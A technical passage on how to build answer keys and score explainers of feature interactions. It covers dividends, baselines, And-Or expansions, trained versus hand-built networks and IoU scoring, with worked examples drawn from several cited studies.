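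They also wrote sums of products with the baseline inside the formula. One contains the term $-1.98x_6(x_4 - 0.94)$, and both variables are 1 in the example input. If the baseline is 0.94 for $x_4$ and 0 for $x_6$, the term has one pattern, {4, 6}, with an effect of about −0.12. If both baselines are 0, the term expands into two patterns, {4, 6} with an effect of −1.98 and {6} with an effect of +1.86. A formula that looks like a plain list of patterns can therefore need an unusual baseline to produce those patterns.

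For some functions, nobody can read off the baseline. Ren, Zhou and colleagues also tried functions published by another group, and could determine the correct baseline value for only 61 of the functions' 92 input variables.

### Why an OR has more patterns than clauses

An And-Or function joins its ANDs with OR instead of adding them. Its output therefore can't go above 1, however many of the ANDs are true. For 0/1 values a and b, "a OR b" equals $a + b - ab$. Therefore

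$$x_1x_2 \text{ OR } x_3x_4 = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

The right-hand side is a sum of products, so its terms are the patterns when all four inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. There are three patterns, with effects of 1, 1 and −1, even though the function has only two clauses (the ANDs that the OR joins). The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has an effect of −1 because the function outputs 1 when both clauses are true, while the effects of the two clauses add up to 2.

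For any number of clauses $t_1, \dots, t_k$, the rule is

$$t_1 \text{ OR } \dots \text{ OR } t_k = 1 - (1-t_1)(1-t_2)\cdots(1-t_k).$$

The OR is 0 only when every clause is 0, and the product on the right is 1 in exactly that case. Multiplying out the right side gives the inclusion-exclusion rule, with one term for each non-empty selection of clauses. Each term is the product of the selected clauses, with a plus sign if their number is odd and a minus sign if it is even.

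Ren and colleagues illustrate their And-Or set with a function that reduces, in 0/1 form, to

$$x_1x_2 \text{ OR } x_2x_3x_4 \text{ OR } x_3x_5.$$

They declare three patterns for it, one per clause. The rule gives seven terms:

| Clauses selected | Set of variables | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| first | {1, 2} | 1 |
| second | {2, 3, 4} | 1 |
| third | {3, 5} | 1 |
| first and second | {1, 2, 3, 4} | −1 |
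| first and third | {1, 2, 3, 5} | −1 |
| second and third | {2, 3, 4, 5} | −1 |
| all three | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 1 |

The seven dividends add up to 1, the function's output. They all have the same absolute size, so ranking patterns by strength cannot separate the three declared ones from the other four. An explainer that computes dividends exactly on this formula will report all seven.

The number of terms can double with every extra clause. Zhang, Xie and colleagues' AND-OR example has five clauses with no variables in common, so it has $2^5 - 1 = 31$ non-zero dividends, all of them 1 or −1. When clauses share variables, some terms may have the same set of variables, and their coefficients add. The majority vote among three variables is $x_1x_2$ OR $x_1x_3$ OR $x_2x_3$, and any two of its clauses together contain all three variables. The set {1, 2, 3} therefore has three terms of −1 and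 one of +1, which add up to a dividend of −2.

The merged terms can also cancel completely. In $x_1x_2$ OR $x_2x_3$ OR $x_3x_4$, the first and third clauses together cover {1, 2, 3, 4}, and so do all three clauses. The first combination contributes −1 and the second +1, so that set has no effect, and five patterns remain instead of seven.

A whole clause can also disappear. In $x_1x_2$ OR $x_1x_2x_3$, the second clause is true only when the first is, so the function is just $x_1x_2$ and {1, 2, 3} has a dividend of 0. A key with one pattern per clause would list a pattern the function doesn't have. The sum $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ does have both patterns.

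The number of non-zero dividends grows even faster in functions that apply OR before AND. The function ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_3$ OR $x_4$) is the product of $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and $x_3 + x_4 - x_3x_4$, so it has nine non-zero dividends. Half of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' 2,048 functions use this order.

### Counting OR as an interaction of its own

Allowing OR patterns as well as AND patterns can shorten these lists. Li and Zhang's OR formula returns a single pattern for $x_1$ OR $x_2$. Like the dividend, it reproduces every masked output, and Li and Zhang proved that no other assignment of effects to OR patterns can.

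The OR formula alone doesn't solve the problem for And-Or functions, because an OR pattern joins single variables, while the clauses of $x_1x_2$ OR $x_3x_4$ are ANDs. Masking turns this function off only if it removes at least one variable from each clause. That condition is ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_3$ OR $x_4$), where $x_i$ now means that variable $i$ is masked. The OR formula therefore assigns nine non-zero effects to this function, and the dividend assigns three, so neither returns just the two clauses.

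Li and Zhang use both kinds of pattern at once. They split the model's output on each masked input into two parts,

$$v_{\text{AND}}(S) = \tfrac12 v(S) + p(S), \qquad v_{\text{OR}}(S) = \tfrac12 v(S) - p(S),$$

and apply the dividend formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second. The number p(S) can be anything, because it cancels when the two parts are added. There is one such number for each subset of the variables, so a function of five variables leaves 32 of them free, and every choice gives a list of patterns that reproduces all the masked outputs exactly.

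Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, show what this freedom does to a known function:

$$f = (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2 \text{ AND } x_3) + (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3) + (x_3 \text{ AND } x_4) + (x_4 \text{ OR } x_5).$$

As written, the function has three AND patterns and one OR pattern. But $x_4$ OR $x_5$ equals $x_4 + x_5 - x_4x_5$, so the same function can also be described with six AND patterns and no OR pattern. Both descriptions are exact, but a tester who expects the four-pattern list would mark the six-pattern list as mostly wrong.

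Li and Zhang's criterion is to choose the description with the smallest total of absolute effects. Here that is the shorter list, which has a total of 4, compared with 6 for the other. No exact description can have a total below 4, because its effects must add up to the rise in output from 0, with everything masked, to 4, with everything kept.

The criterion doesn't always pick a single description, though. For example, $f = x_1 + x_2$ can be described by the patterns {1} and {2}, each with an effect of 1. It can also be described by an AND pattern and an OR pattern, both on {1, 2} and each with an effect of 1. If one variable is kept, only the OR contributes and the output is 1. If both are kept, the AND contributes too and the output is 2. Both descriptions have two patterns whose effects total 2, but the first has no interactions and the second has two. Mixtures of the two also have a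 total of 2, so infinitely many descriptions tie on the total.

The same kind of freedom affects trained networks. Chen and colleagues ran the minimisation twice on one sentence with a BERT language model, starting from different values of p. The two lists of the 100 strongest interactions had only 21% in common. They attribute this to local minima with similar totals, but the total is a convex function of p, so all its local minima have the same total. Either the two runs reached different minima with the same total, as with $x_1 + x_2$, or at least one of them stopped before it reached the minimum. In the first case, better optimisation wouldn't make the lists agree.

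Their remedy is to explain several networks trained for the same task together and to prefer splits in which the networks share patterns, which made the lists agree more across networks. Agreement may be a good reason to prefer one description of a language model, but it can't determine which interactions are correct for a formula, because there are no other networks to compare it with. The author of the test has to choose the split and state it, or write functions and limit the patterns so that no choice is needed.

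### Two thresholds in the And-Or set

Ren and colleagues' own And-Or set, which they call manually labelled, uses real numbers instead of 0/1 variables. It has 10 functions, such as

$$(x_1>0 \text{ AND } x_2>0) \text{ OR } (x_2>0 \text{ AND } x_3>0 \text{ AND } x_4>0) \text{ OR } (x_3>0 \text{ AND } x_5>0).$$

For each function, Ren and colleagues drew 100,000 inputs of eight variables from a Gaussian distribution and used the formula to label each input 0 or 1. They then trained two networks on the labelled data and, according to the main paper, treated the formula's patterns as the ground truth for those networks.

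The label and the answer key use different thresholds. A variable counts as true for the label when it is above 0, but a clause enters the key only if all its variables are above 0.5. Ren and colleagues give two examples, both with all five variables above 0:

| Input | Clauses true for the label | Clauses in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0.8 | {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5} | {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5} |
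| 0.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.1, 0.9 | {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5} | {1, 2}, {3, 5} |

With a baseline of 0, the formula has the same seven dividends at both of these inputs, so no explainer run on the formula could show that {2, 3, 4} belongs in one key and not in the other.

The higher threshold makes more sense for a trained network. Its output usually changes gradually, so a variable at 0.1 may act almost like one at 0, and a clause containing it may have little effect. Ren and colleagues want to count only "significantly activated" patterns. But 0.5 is a judgement about how networks respond and doesn't follow from the formula. If a network learned a sharp step at 0, it would use {2, 3, 4} on the second input, but the key would omit it.

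The gap affects many inputs. If the Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a variable is above 0 half the time and above 0.5 about 31% of the time. When a two-variable clause is true for the label, it is in the key for only 38% of inputs. For a three-variable clause, the share is 23%.

For the example function as a whole, 47% of random inputs have the label 1, but only 20% have at least one pattern in the answer key. The key is therefore empty for more than half of the positive inputs and for all the negative ones. The tester has to decide how to handle inputs with an empty key.

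If the baseline for a masked variable is its average value, the variable is set to 0, which is exactly where the label switches. The formula treats the variable as false, because only values above 0 count as true. A trained network's output around 0, however, is likely to be somewhere between its outputs for true and false. A baseline well below 0, such as −1, would represent "false" more clearly, though it would no longer be the average.

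### What the designer has to state

The same formula can have several correct answer keys, so anyone who writes a test should publish five choices with it. The table below shows these choices for Ren and colleagues' four sets. Its baseline column gives the values for which the key is correct for the formula.

| Set | Kinds of pattern | Coefficients | Terms share variables | Baseline | Threshold |
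|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-Mul | AND | all 1 | yes | 0 | none |
| Add-Mul with coefficients | AND | one per term, in the key | yes | 0 | none |
| Sigmoid terms | AND | vary, not in the key | not in the published examples | 0 or 1, depending on the variable | sigmoid above 0.5 |
| Manually labelled And-Or | AND | none | yes | 0 or lower | 0 for the label, 0.5 for the key |

The designer should say whether the key contains only AND patterns or OR patterns too. If it contains only AND patterns, the key for an And-Or function should be its full expansion, which has seven patterns in the example above. To get a key of three patterns, the designer can replace OR with addition, which turns the And-Or function into an Add-Mul function. If the key allows OR patterns, it needs a rule for choosing among equivalent descriptions.

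**Coefficients.** When the explainer runs on the formula itself, it finds a coefficient of 0.01 as easily as one of 5, because its arithmetic is exact. Small coefficients are harder to find if a network first has to learn the function. Chen and colleagues prove that if each masked output contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the dividend of a set of k variables has variance $2^k\sigma^2$. The typical error in a dividend is therefore 2.8 times the error in an output for three variables and 16 times for eight. Terms with more variables need larger coefficients to stand out from the noise.

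In a sum, variables shared between patterns do not change the known interactions, but they make the test harder for measures such as SI, which credit a set for larger patterns that contain it. In an OR, shared variables determine which terms of the expansion merge or cancel. The designer should at least check that no clause contains another.

Each variable needs its own baseline value, because a variable that contributes by being 0 needs a different baseline from one that contributes by being 1. The tester has to give the explainer the same baseline values. Otherwise the test measures both whether the explainer finds patterns and whether it guesses the baseline. It is fair to test baseline guesses for a method that learns baseline values, but they need a separate score.

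For real-valued inputs, the simplest choice is to use one threshold for both the label and the key. If the designer wants to leave out borderline cases, dropping every input with a variable between 0 and 0.5 is cleaner than keeping the input and removing the clause from its key.

Once these choices are fixed, a designer can check the key without using the explainer. For each of the $2^n$ masked inputs, the designer adds the effects of the listed patterns that have no masked variables and compares the total with the function's output. Only one list of AND patterns matches the function on every masked input, so for an AND vocabulary a match on all of them proves that the key is right. If the three patterns declared for $x_1x_2$ OR $x_2x_3x_4$ OR $x_3x_5$ each have an effect of 1, they fail the check when nothing is masked, because their effects add up to 3 and the function outputs 1.

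## Choosing what to test on: the formula, a trained network or a hand-built one

An explainer needs a function that it can run on masked inputs. The tester can supply the formula itself, a network trained on data labelled with the formula, or a network with weights set by hand to compute it. Because the answer key describes the formula, this choice determines the possible causes of a wrong answer from the explainer.

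### Running the explainer on the formula

Ren and colleagues ran their explainer directly on the Add-Mul functions and on the functions with sigmoid terms. A few lines of code that compute the formula replace the network, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Nothing is trained, so a wrong answer has to come from the explainer, its settings or the answer key. The explainer may have a bug, estimate its scores from too few samples, or use a baseline value that doesn't suit the formula. It may also use a different definition of interaction from the answer key, as SI does.

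If the explainer computes dividends exactly, the algebra that makes each term of a sum a pattern also guarantees that the explainer will return those terms. The test is still worth running because it immediately exposes sign errors and mistakes in numbering the subsets, which are easy to make. But a perfect score only confirms that the code implements the computation correctly.

Formulas also make the ranking easy. Two variables that share no term have an interaction of exactly 0, so even a very weak true pattern ranks above them. A trained network usually responds a little to almost any combination of inputs, so other combinations can outrank a weak true pattern.

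### The same test on formulas and on fitted models

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured how much this matters. The study mainly concerns a way of telling an AND from an OR within one prediction, but it also tests whether explainers find the right pairs of variables, first on a known function and then on models fitted to data from it. There are eight input variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and eight functions:

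| Scenario | Function | Pairs that interact |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | a weighted sum of four variables | none |
| Pair | $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$ | {3, 4} |
| Suppressor | $2x_1 - 5x_1x_2 + x_3$ | {1, 2} |
| Two pairs | $3x_1x_2 - 3x_3x_4 + x_5$ | {1, 2}, {3, 4} |
| XOR | XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, plus $0.5x_3$ | {1, 2} |
| Three-way | $10x_1x_2x_3$ | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| Conditional | $4x_1x_2$ if $x_5 > 0.5$, otherwise $x_1$ | {1, 2}, {1, 5}, {2, 5} |
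| Correlated | as Pair, but $x_1$ and $x_3$ are correlated | {3, 4} |

For the fitted models, Oh drew 3,000 training rows from each function, added a little noise and trained a random forest, XGBoost and a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network). A random forest averages many decision trees, while XGBoost adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each explainer then scored all 28 pairs of variables on 20 test inputs, and Oh repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

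The score is precision@k. If k pairs truly interact, it is the share of the explainer's k highest-ranked pairs that are among them. These are the averages over the seven scenarios that contain an interaction:

| Explainer | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | – | 0.906 | 0.912 | – |
| Oh's method | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
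| Friedman's H (one ranking per data set) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.152 |

k-SII is a version of the Shapley interaction index that spreads the prediction over sets up to a chosen size, here pairs. (The k in its name is that size and has nothing to do with precision@k.) TreeSHAP-IQ computes interaction values exactly, but only for decision trees. Oh's method replaces one or both variables of a pair with values from other rows and leaves the remaining variables as they are. Friedman's H looks at the model's average response to two variables and measures how much of its variation comes from their interaction. Unlike the other methods, it gives a single ranking for the whole data set.

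k-SII lost between 5 and 6 points when a fitted model replaced the true function. Its settings stayed the same, so the loss must have something to do with the models. The additive scenario shows what they did. On the true function, k-SII gave every pair a score of 0. On the fitted models its largest score was 0.042 for the random forest, 0.038 for XGBoost and 0.012 for the neural network, measured in standard deviations of the output. These scores can't be sampling noise, because the terms of a purely additive model cancel on every sample. The models had learned small interactions that the data didn't contain, and an explainer should report them.

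Such small interactions are a problem when the true one is weak. In the pair scenario, the interaction at a given input is $5(x_3 - 0.5)(x_4 - 0.5)$, which is close to zero when either variable is near 0.5. At $x_3 = 0.55$ and $x_4 = 0.6$ it is 0.025, about 2% of the output's standard deviation. k-SII's largest false score on the fitted models averaged 2 to 3%, and the true interaction in this scenario is weaker than 3% for about one input in eight. A false pair can then rank first, and the explainer loses a point for what may be a correct description of the model.

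Oh's method missed a perfect score even on the true functions, probably because of the conditional scenario. When $x_5$ is at most 0.5, the function in that scenario is $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no influence. The method leaves $x_5$ at its actual value, so it gives {1, 2} a score of 0, tied with the 25 pairs that never interact. That score is correct for such an input, and the answer key is wrong there because it lists {1, 2} for the whole scenario.

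Friedman's H was perfect on the true functions but fell to 0.152 on the neural network, where a random ranking would score about 0.06. A likely reason is that H is a ratio, the share of a pair's joint variation that is due to interaction. In the pair scenario, that share is only a seventh for $x_3$ and $x_4$. A neural network also responds very slightly to variables that the function never uses. If half of its response to two such variables is interaction, that pair scores one half and outranks the true pair. The true function does not respond to unused variables at all, so this does not happen there.

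The neural networks had learned the right pairs. When Oh averaged k-SII's scores over the test inputs, the true pairs ranked first in every scenario and for every model. H's failure on the same networks was therefore due to H itself, yet a tester who had used only the formulas would have rated it perfect. So testing on a trained network can reveal a weakness that testing on a formula misses, provided that the tester runs several explainers on the same network.

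### Whose error is it?

A tester with only one explainer can't make that comparison. Ren and colleagues trained two five-layer networks for each of ten And-Or functions, one plain and one with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They scored the explainer on 1,000 training samples per network, and the average fell short of 1. They attribute the shortfall to the networks, which may not have learned the declared patterns. That may be right, but their answer key lists only three of the example function's seven equally strong patterns, so an explainer could score below 1 even on a network that computes the function perfectly.

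Researchers who study graph neural networks, whose input is a graph of nodes and links such as a molecule, met this difficulty early. They often test an explainer by planting a small shape, or motif, in a graph, letting the motif determine the label, and counting the explainer as correct if it returns the motif. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, objected that the network may not use the motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of their reasons.

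One problem is the bias term, a constant that a network adds to its output. Suppose graphs of one class contain motif A and graphs of the other contain motif B. A network can detect only B and let the constant produce the answer "A" whenever B is absent. No explainer can then find motif A in the network's computation, because the network doesn't use it. The same can happen with an And-Or function, where the dividends would assign the constant's effect to the empty set.

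An explainer can also score well for the wrong reason. If the motif always lies next to the node being explained, a method that returns the nearest nodes will look accurate. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that for some existing benchmarks, even a randomly chosen node or link can match the ground-truth explanation. The remedy for And-Or functions is to score a trivial guesser alongside the explainer, such as one that always returns the single variables.

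Two more reasons concern the network itself. It may have learned the task badly, or its architecture may force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif. Faber and colleagues designed three synthetic benchmarks to avoid these problems. The benchmarks still use a trained network, however, and careful data can make the network more likely to learn the intended rule but can't guarantee it.

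In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both mattered for the label, but a network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. Similarly, Oh found that when one variable in tabular data was nearly a copy of another, the fitted models relied mainly on one of the two. For XGBoost, the copy had no relevant effect in 72% of cases.

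*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this uncertainty the blame problem. It arises when an explanation scores badly and nobody can tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. One of the paper's examples is a published benchmark that generates clusters of points, with an answer key listing which variables matter for each cluster. The key lists the horizontal variable as irrelevant for one cluster, although the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates the points by that variable.

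The paper finds the same problem in almost every other kind of test. Masking the important inputs and watching the output relies on the network's output for unusual inputs. Randomising the weights relies on the assumption that a randomised network has lost what it learned. The one exception is explaining a model that people can read. In logistic regression, the log-odds are a sum of terms, one per variable, and each term can serve as the correct score for its variable. A test of interactions needs a readable model with products in it, such as an Add-Mul function, because a plain sum has no interactions.

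Akhavan Rahnama also acknowledges that explainers are meant for models that people can't interpret, so success on interpretable models doesn't show that explainers work where people need them. Anyone who wants evidence about networks therefore has a reason to accept the blame problem and try to reduce it.

### Checks on a trained network

The blame problem is easier to handle for And-Or functions than for photographs. With 8 or 12 variables, a tester can run the network on every masked input and compare its outputs with the formula's. The comparison has to cover the masked inputs because the dividends are calculated from the outputs on them and ordinary test data contain hardly any.

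To find the effect of {1, 2} among eight variables, an explainer uses the outputs for four inputs, each with at least six variables at their baseline values. If the Gaussian variables in Ren and colleagues' And-Or data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the baseline is 0, the chance that any of the 100,000 training samples has the other six variables all within 0.1 of zero is about 1 in 40. Training therefore constrains the network's output there almost not at all directly, and high accuracy on fresh Gaussian samples wouldn't reveal an error.

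Errors on heavily masked inputs also affect the most dividends. Every dividend adds or subtracts the output on the fully masked input, so if the network is wrong by 0.3 there, all 256 dividends shift by 0.3. The same error on the unmasked input changes only the full set's dividend. Checking all 256 maskings of each of the 1,000 samples that Ren and colleagues scored would require 256,000 runs of a small network, which takes little compute.

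With 0/1 variables, the tester can put every masked input into the training data. The University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* have 12 Boolean features and contain each of the 4,096 possible inputs exactly once. The label is a basic Boolean function of the first columns, such as the XOR of two features. If the baseline is 0, masking a variable in any row gives another row in the table. Drawing 4,096 rows at random with replacement would miss about 37% of the possible inputs, and could easily miss the all-zeros row, which is used to compute every dividend.

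Training on every row leaves no data to check whether the network has only memorised the examples. This does no harm here because the rows are all the possible inputs, and a network that is accurate on them is accurate everywhere. With a baseline of 0.5, masked inputs would no longer be rows of the table, and the tester would have to check $3^{12}$ = 531,441 combinations of 0, 1 and 0.5. The Würzburg data also include a column that lists the relevant features for each row, but it doesn't show which features interact, so a test of interactions still needs dividends derived from the formula.

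However, a classifier can label the whole table correctly even if its log-odds lack the expected interaction. For example, a classifier with log-odds of $-4 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$ predicts 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND, but its log-odds contain no interaction. A tester who expects the interaction {1, 2} will mark a correct explanation of those log-odds wrong.

The tester should compute the network's exact dividends from its outputs on all masked inputs and compare them with the formula's. A network trained to reproduce the formula's value, 0 or 1, has a good chance of matching them. A classifier can get every label right just by putting its log-odds on the correct side of zero, so its dividends may differ from the formula's. Ren and colleagues describe their And-Or networks as regression models in the main text but as binary classifiers in the appendix, so anyone who repeats their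 test has to choose between the two.

The network's outputs must be very close to the formula's to guarantee that their interactions match. The dividend of a set of $s$ variables adds and subtracts $2^s$ outputs, so if each output is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the dividend can be wrong by as much as $2^s\varepsilon$. With eight variables and true effects of 1, errors below 1/512, or about 0.002, guarantee that every true pattern outranks every false one. Larger errors often partly cancel, but the tester has to calculate the dividends to check whether they cancel enough.

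Once the tester has the network's dividends, a wrong answer can be assigned to the network or to the explainer:

| Strongest patterns in the network's exact dividends | Explainer's answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| same as the formula's | same as the formula's | no error |
| same as the formula's | different | the explainer is wrong |
| different from the formula's | same as the network's | the explainer is right, and the network learned something else |
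| different from the formula's | same as the formula's | the explainer is wrong about the network but gets a perfect score |

The last case can occur because an explainer that favours short lists may omit patterns that the network uses. The table uses dividends as the standard. For an explainer that estimates a different quantity, such as SI, the tester can compute that quantity exactly on both the network and the formula and compare those values instead.

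If the explainer computes exact dividends with the same baseline, its score on a trained network measures only how well the network learned the formula. This test makes sense for methods that estimate dividends by sampling, learn their own baseline values, or split the output between AND and OR patterns.

The tester should also train several networks from different random starting weights. Ren and colleagues trained one network of each architecture per function, so the effect of chance on their scores is unknown. Oh used five seeds, and the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* repeats each experiment ten times by default. A false pattern that appears in only one of ten networks is probably an accident of training, while one that appears in all ten suggests a cause in the data, the architecture or the explainer. Repetition can't replace the comparison of dividends, because additive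 log-odds for an AND could well recur with every seed.

### Setting the weights by hand

A tester who builds the network knows what it computes and doesn't have to find out what it learned. For And-Or functions this takes very few neurons. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For 0/1 inputs, the AND of k variables is ReLU of their sum minus k − 1, which is 1 only if all of them are 1. The OR of several 0/1 values is 1 − ReLU(1 − their sum). Ren and colleagues' example, $x_1x_2$ OR $x_2x_3x_4$ OR $x_3x_5$, then needs three neurons for the clauses,

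$$a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad b = \text{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2), \quad c = \text{ReLU}(x_3 + x_5 - 1),$$

and one more for the output, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$. This network agrees with the formula on all 32 inputs.

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) used much the same arithmetic to build an image classifier. Four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, detect simple shapes and combine them into "concepts" with AND, OR and NOT. Three more layers combine concepts at different positions into classes. One class requires a concept at exactly one of two positions, which is an XOR. Brandt and colleagues argue that setting the weights by hand is easier than designing training data that force a network to learn the intended rule, if such data are possible at all.

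Even with every weight known, they had to decide how to explain OR. When both inputs of an OR were active, they split the credit between them, a convention that doesn't follow from the weights. They left out images of classes that require an OR concept to be absent, because they found the correct explanation ambiguous. So a designer who builds the network by hand knows what it computes but still has to choose what counts as the correct explanation.

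Zhang, Li and colleagues built a network that finds the most common colour among the patches in an image. Its detector for one colour is an AND. Three groups of neurons detect whether the red, green and blue values match, and another neuron applies ReLU to the sum of the three results minus 2. Later layers count the matching pixels. The designers therefore know which pixels matter and that the background colour represents absence.

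They could then test how much the baseline matters. Integrated Gradients, an explainer that adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, failed their test with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey only 20 steps out of 255 from black. On a trained network, nobody could have known which baseline was correct.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also made a second version of the network with extra channels that respond only to colours outside the design. The two versions agree on ordinary images, but the second gives erratic outputs when pixels are replaced with an unfamiliar colour. This let them check a popular kind of test, which alters pixels in order of their supposed importance and records the output. They ranked the explainers with three such tests and compared each ranking with the ranking based on the true answer,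 using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Test | Without erratic outputs | With erratic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The two versions differ only in how they handle unfamiliar colours, so that difference must cause the drop. Dividends also depend on the network's response to altered inputs, so a tester could make the same comparison to measure how much this problem affects a method for finding interactions.

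For many explainers, though, testing on a hand-built network adds nothing to testing on the formula. Dividends, SI and STI are the same for both if the network agrees with the formula on every masked input. A hand-built network is useful for explainers that use the network's internals, such as its gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each input. It is also useful when the masked inputs have values other than 0 or 1.

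The AND of two variables shows why. The product $x_1x_2$ and the neuron ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1$) agree on all four 0/1 inputs, so with a baseline of 0 both have a single pattern, {1, 2}, with an effect of 1. With a baseline of 0.5 and both inputs at 1, the outputs are no longer the same:

| Variables kept | Product: output | Product: dividend | Neuron: output | Neuron: dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
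| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {2} | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

With this baseline, the neuron's inputs don't interact, even though it computes AND perfectly on 0/1 inputs. An answer key copied from the formula would therefore be wrong for this neuron.

The main drawback of a hand-built network is that it is less realistic than a trained one. One of the networks in *AttributionLab* has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as ResNet-8, a small standard image classifier, but Zhang, Li and colleagues concede that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network. Each of its neurons has a single, clear function, whereas training tends to produce many small, unintended effects, like the interactions that Oh's models learned from purely additive data. An explainer that easily separates patterns from exact zeros may still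 fail to find them among hundreds of small effects.

Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore use their network only to rule explainers out. If an explainer is supposed to work for any network, failing on one shows that it doesn't, but passing on one doesn't show that it works on the others. A designer can make the test harder by adding small effects of known size, for instance a term of $0.05x_1x_4$ to the And-Or function above. Both the formula and the key then change in a known way. The difficulty is choosing effects that resemble those that training produces, which requires measuring trained networks.

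## Running the explainer and scoring its answer

The scoring works the same way whether the explainer runs on a formula, a trained network or a network with hand-set weights. Ren and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Choose an input, such as a random row of 0s and 1s.
2. List the ground-truth patterns for that input and count them. The count is m.
3. Run the model on all $2^n$ masked versions of the input and compute the effect of every set of variables.
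4. Sort the sets by the absolute value of their effects and keep the m strongest, the top-m.
5. Divide the number of sets that are in both lists by the number that are in either. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
6. Do the same for other inputs and functions, and average the scores.

Sorting by absolute value ranks an effect of −2 equally with one of +2. Keeping exactly m sets means every explainer is scored on the same number of sets, which Ren and colleagues want for a fair comparison.

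The averaging has to come last because the ground-truth patterns change from input to input. Averaging the effects before ranking them can hide mistakes on individual inputs, as it did in Oh's tests.

### Computing all the effects

Computing the dividend of a set S from its definition means adding and subtracting $2^{|S|}$ outputs. Over all sets this comes to $3^n$ terms, or 59,049 for ten variables. Ren and colleagues prove a property that allows a shorter method. The effect of S together with variable i is the effect of S when i is always present, minus the effect of S when i is masked. A program can therefore start with the table of outputs and take the variables one at a time. From the entry for each set that contains the variable, it subtracts the entry for the same set without it. With ten variables this takes 5,120 subtractions.

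For the OR of two variables, the table changes as follows:

| | empty | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After variable 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After variable 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last row contains the dividends. SI and STI are weighted sums of dividends, so the tester can compute them from the same row without running the model again.

With 0/1 variables and a baseline of 0, masking any input gives one of the $2^n$ possible inputs, so a single table of 1,024 outputs covers every input of a ten-variable function. Scoring all 1,024 inputs instead of a random sample needs no extra runs and removes sampling error. With real-valued inputs, each input needs its own table.

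### A worked example

Take the function

$$v(x) = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_1x_4x_5 + x_5x_6$$

and the input where $x_6$ is 0 and the other five variables are 1. The last term is off, so the ground-truth patterns are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4, 5}, and m is 3. These are the effects, with a baseline of 0:

| Set | Dividend | SI | STI, k = 2 | STI, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
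| {1, 4, 5} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {1} | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} and {3}, each | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| {4} and {5}, each | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 4}, {1, 5} and {4, 5}, each | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| all others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three strongest dividends are the three true patterns, so the IoU is 3/3 = 1. STI of order 3 also scores 1.

SI gives variable 1 half the effect of each pair and a third of the effect of the triple, for a total of 4/3. Variable 1 ranks first, leaving room for only two of the true patterns. The two lists share two sets and contain four distinct sets in total, so the IoU is 2/4 = 0.5.

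STI of order 2 cannot return a triple. It finds {1, 2} and {1, 3}, but its third answer is a pair from {1, 4, 5}, so it also scores 0.5.

In the second input, $x_3$ is 0 and the other variables are 1. The patterns are {1, 2}, {1, 4, 5} and {5, 6}. Variable 1 is in only two of them, so its SI value falls to 5/6, below the value of 1 for each true pattern. SI now scores 1, while STI of order 2 again scores 0.5. Over the two inputs, the averages are 0.75 for SI, 0.5 for STI of order 2, and 1 for both STI of order 3 and the dividends.

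### The price of one wrong pattern

If k of the explainer's m patterns are correct, the two lists together contain 2m − k different patterns, because the k shared ones count once. Therefore

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{k}{2m-k}.$$

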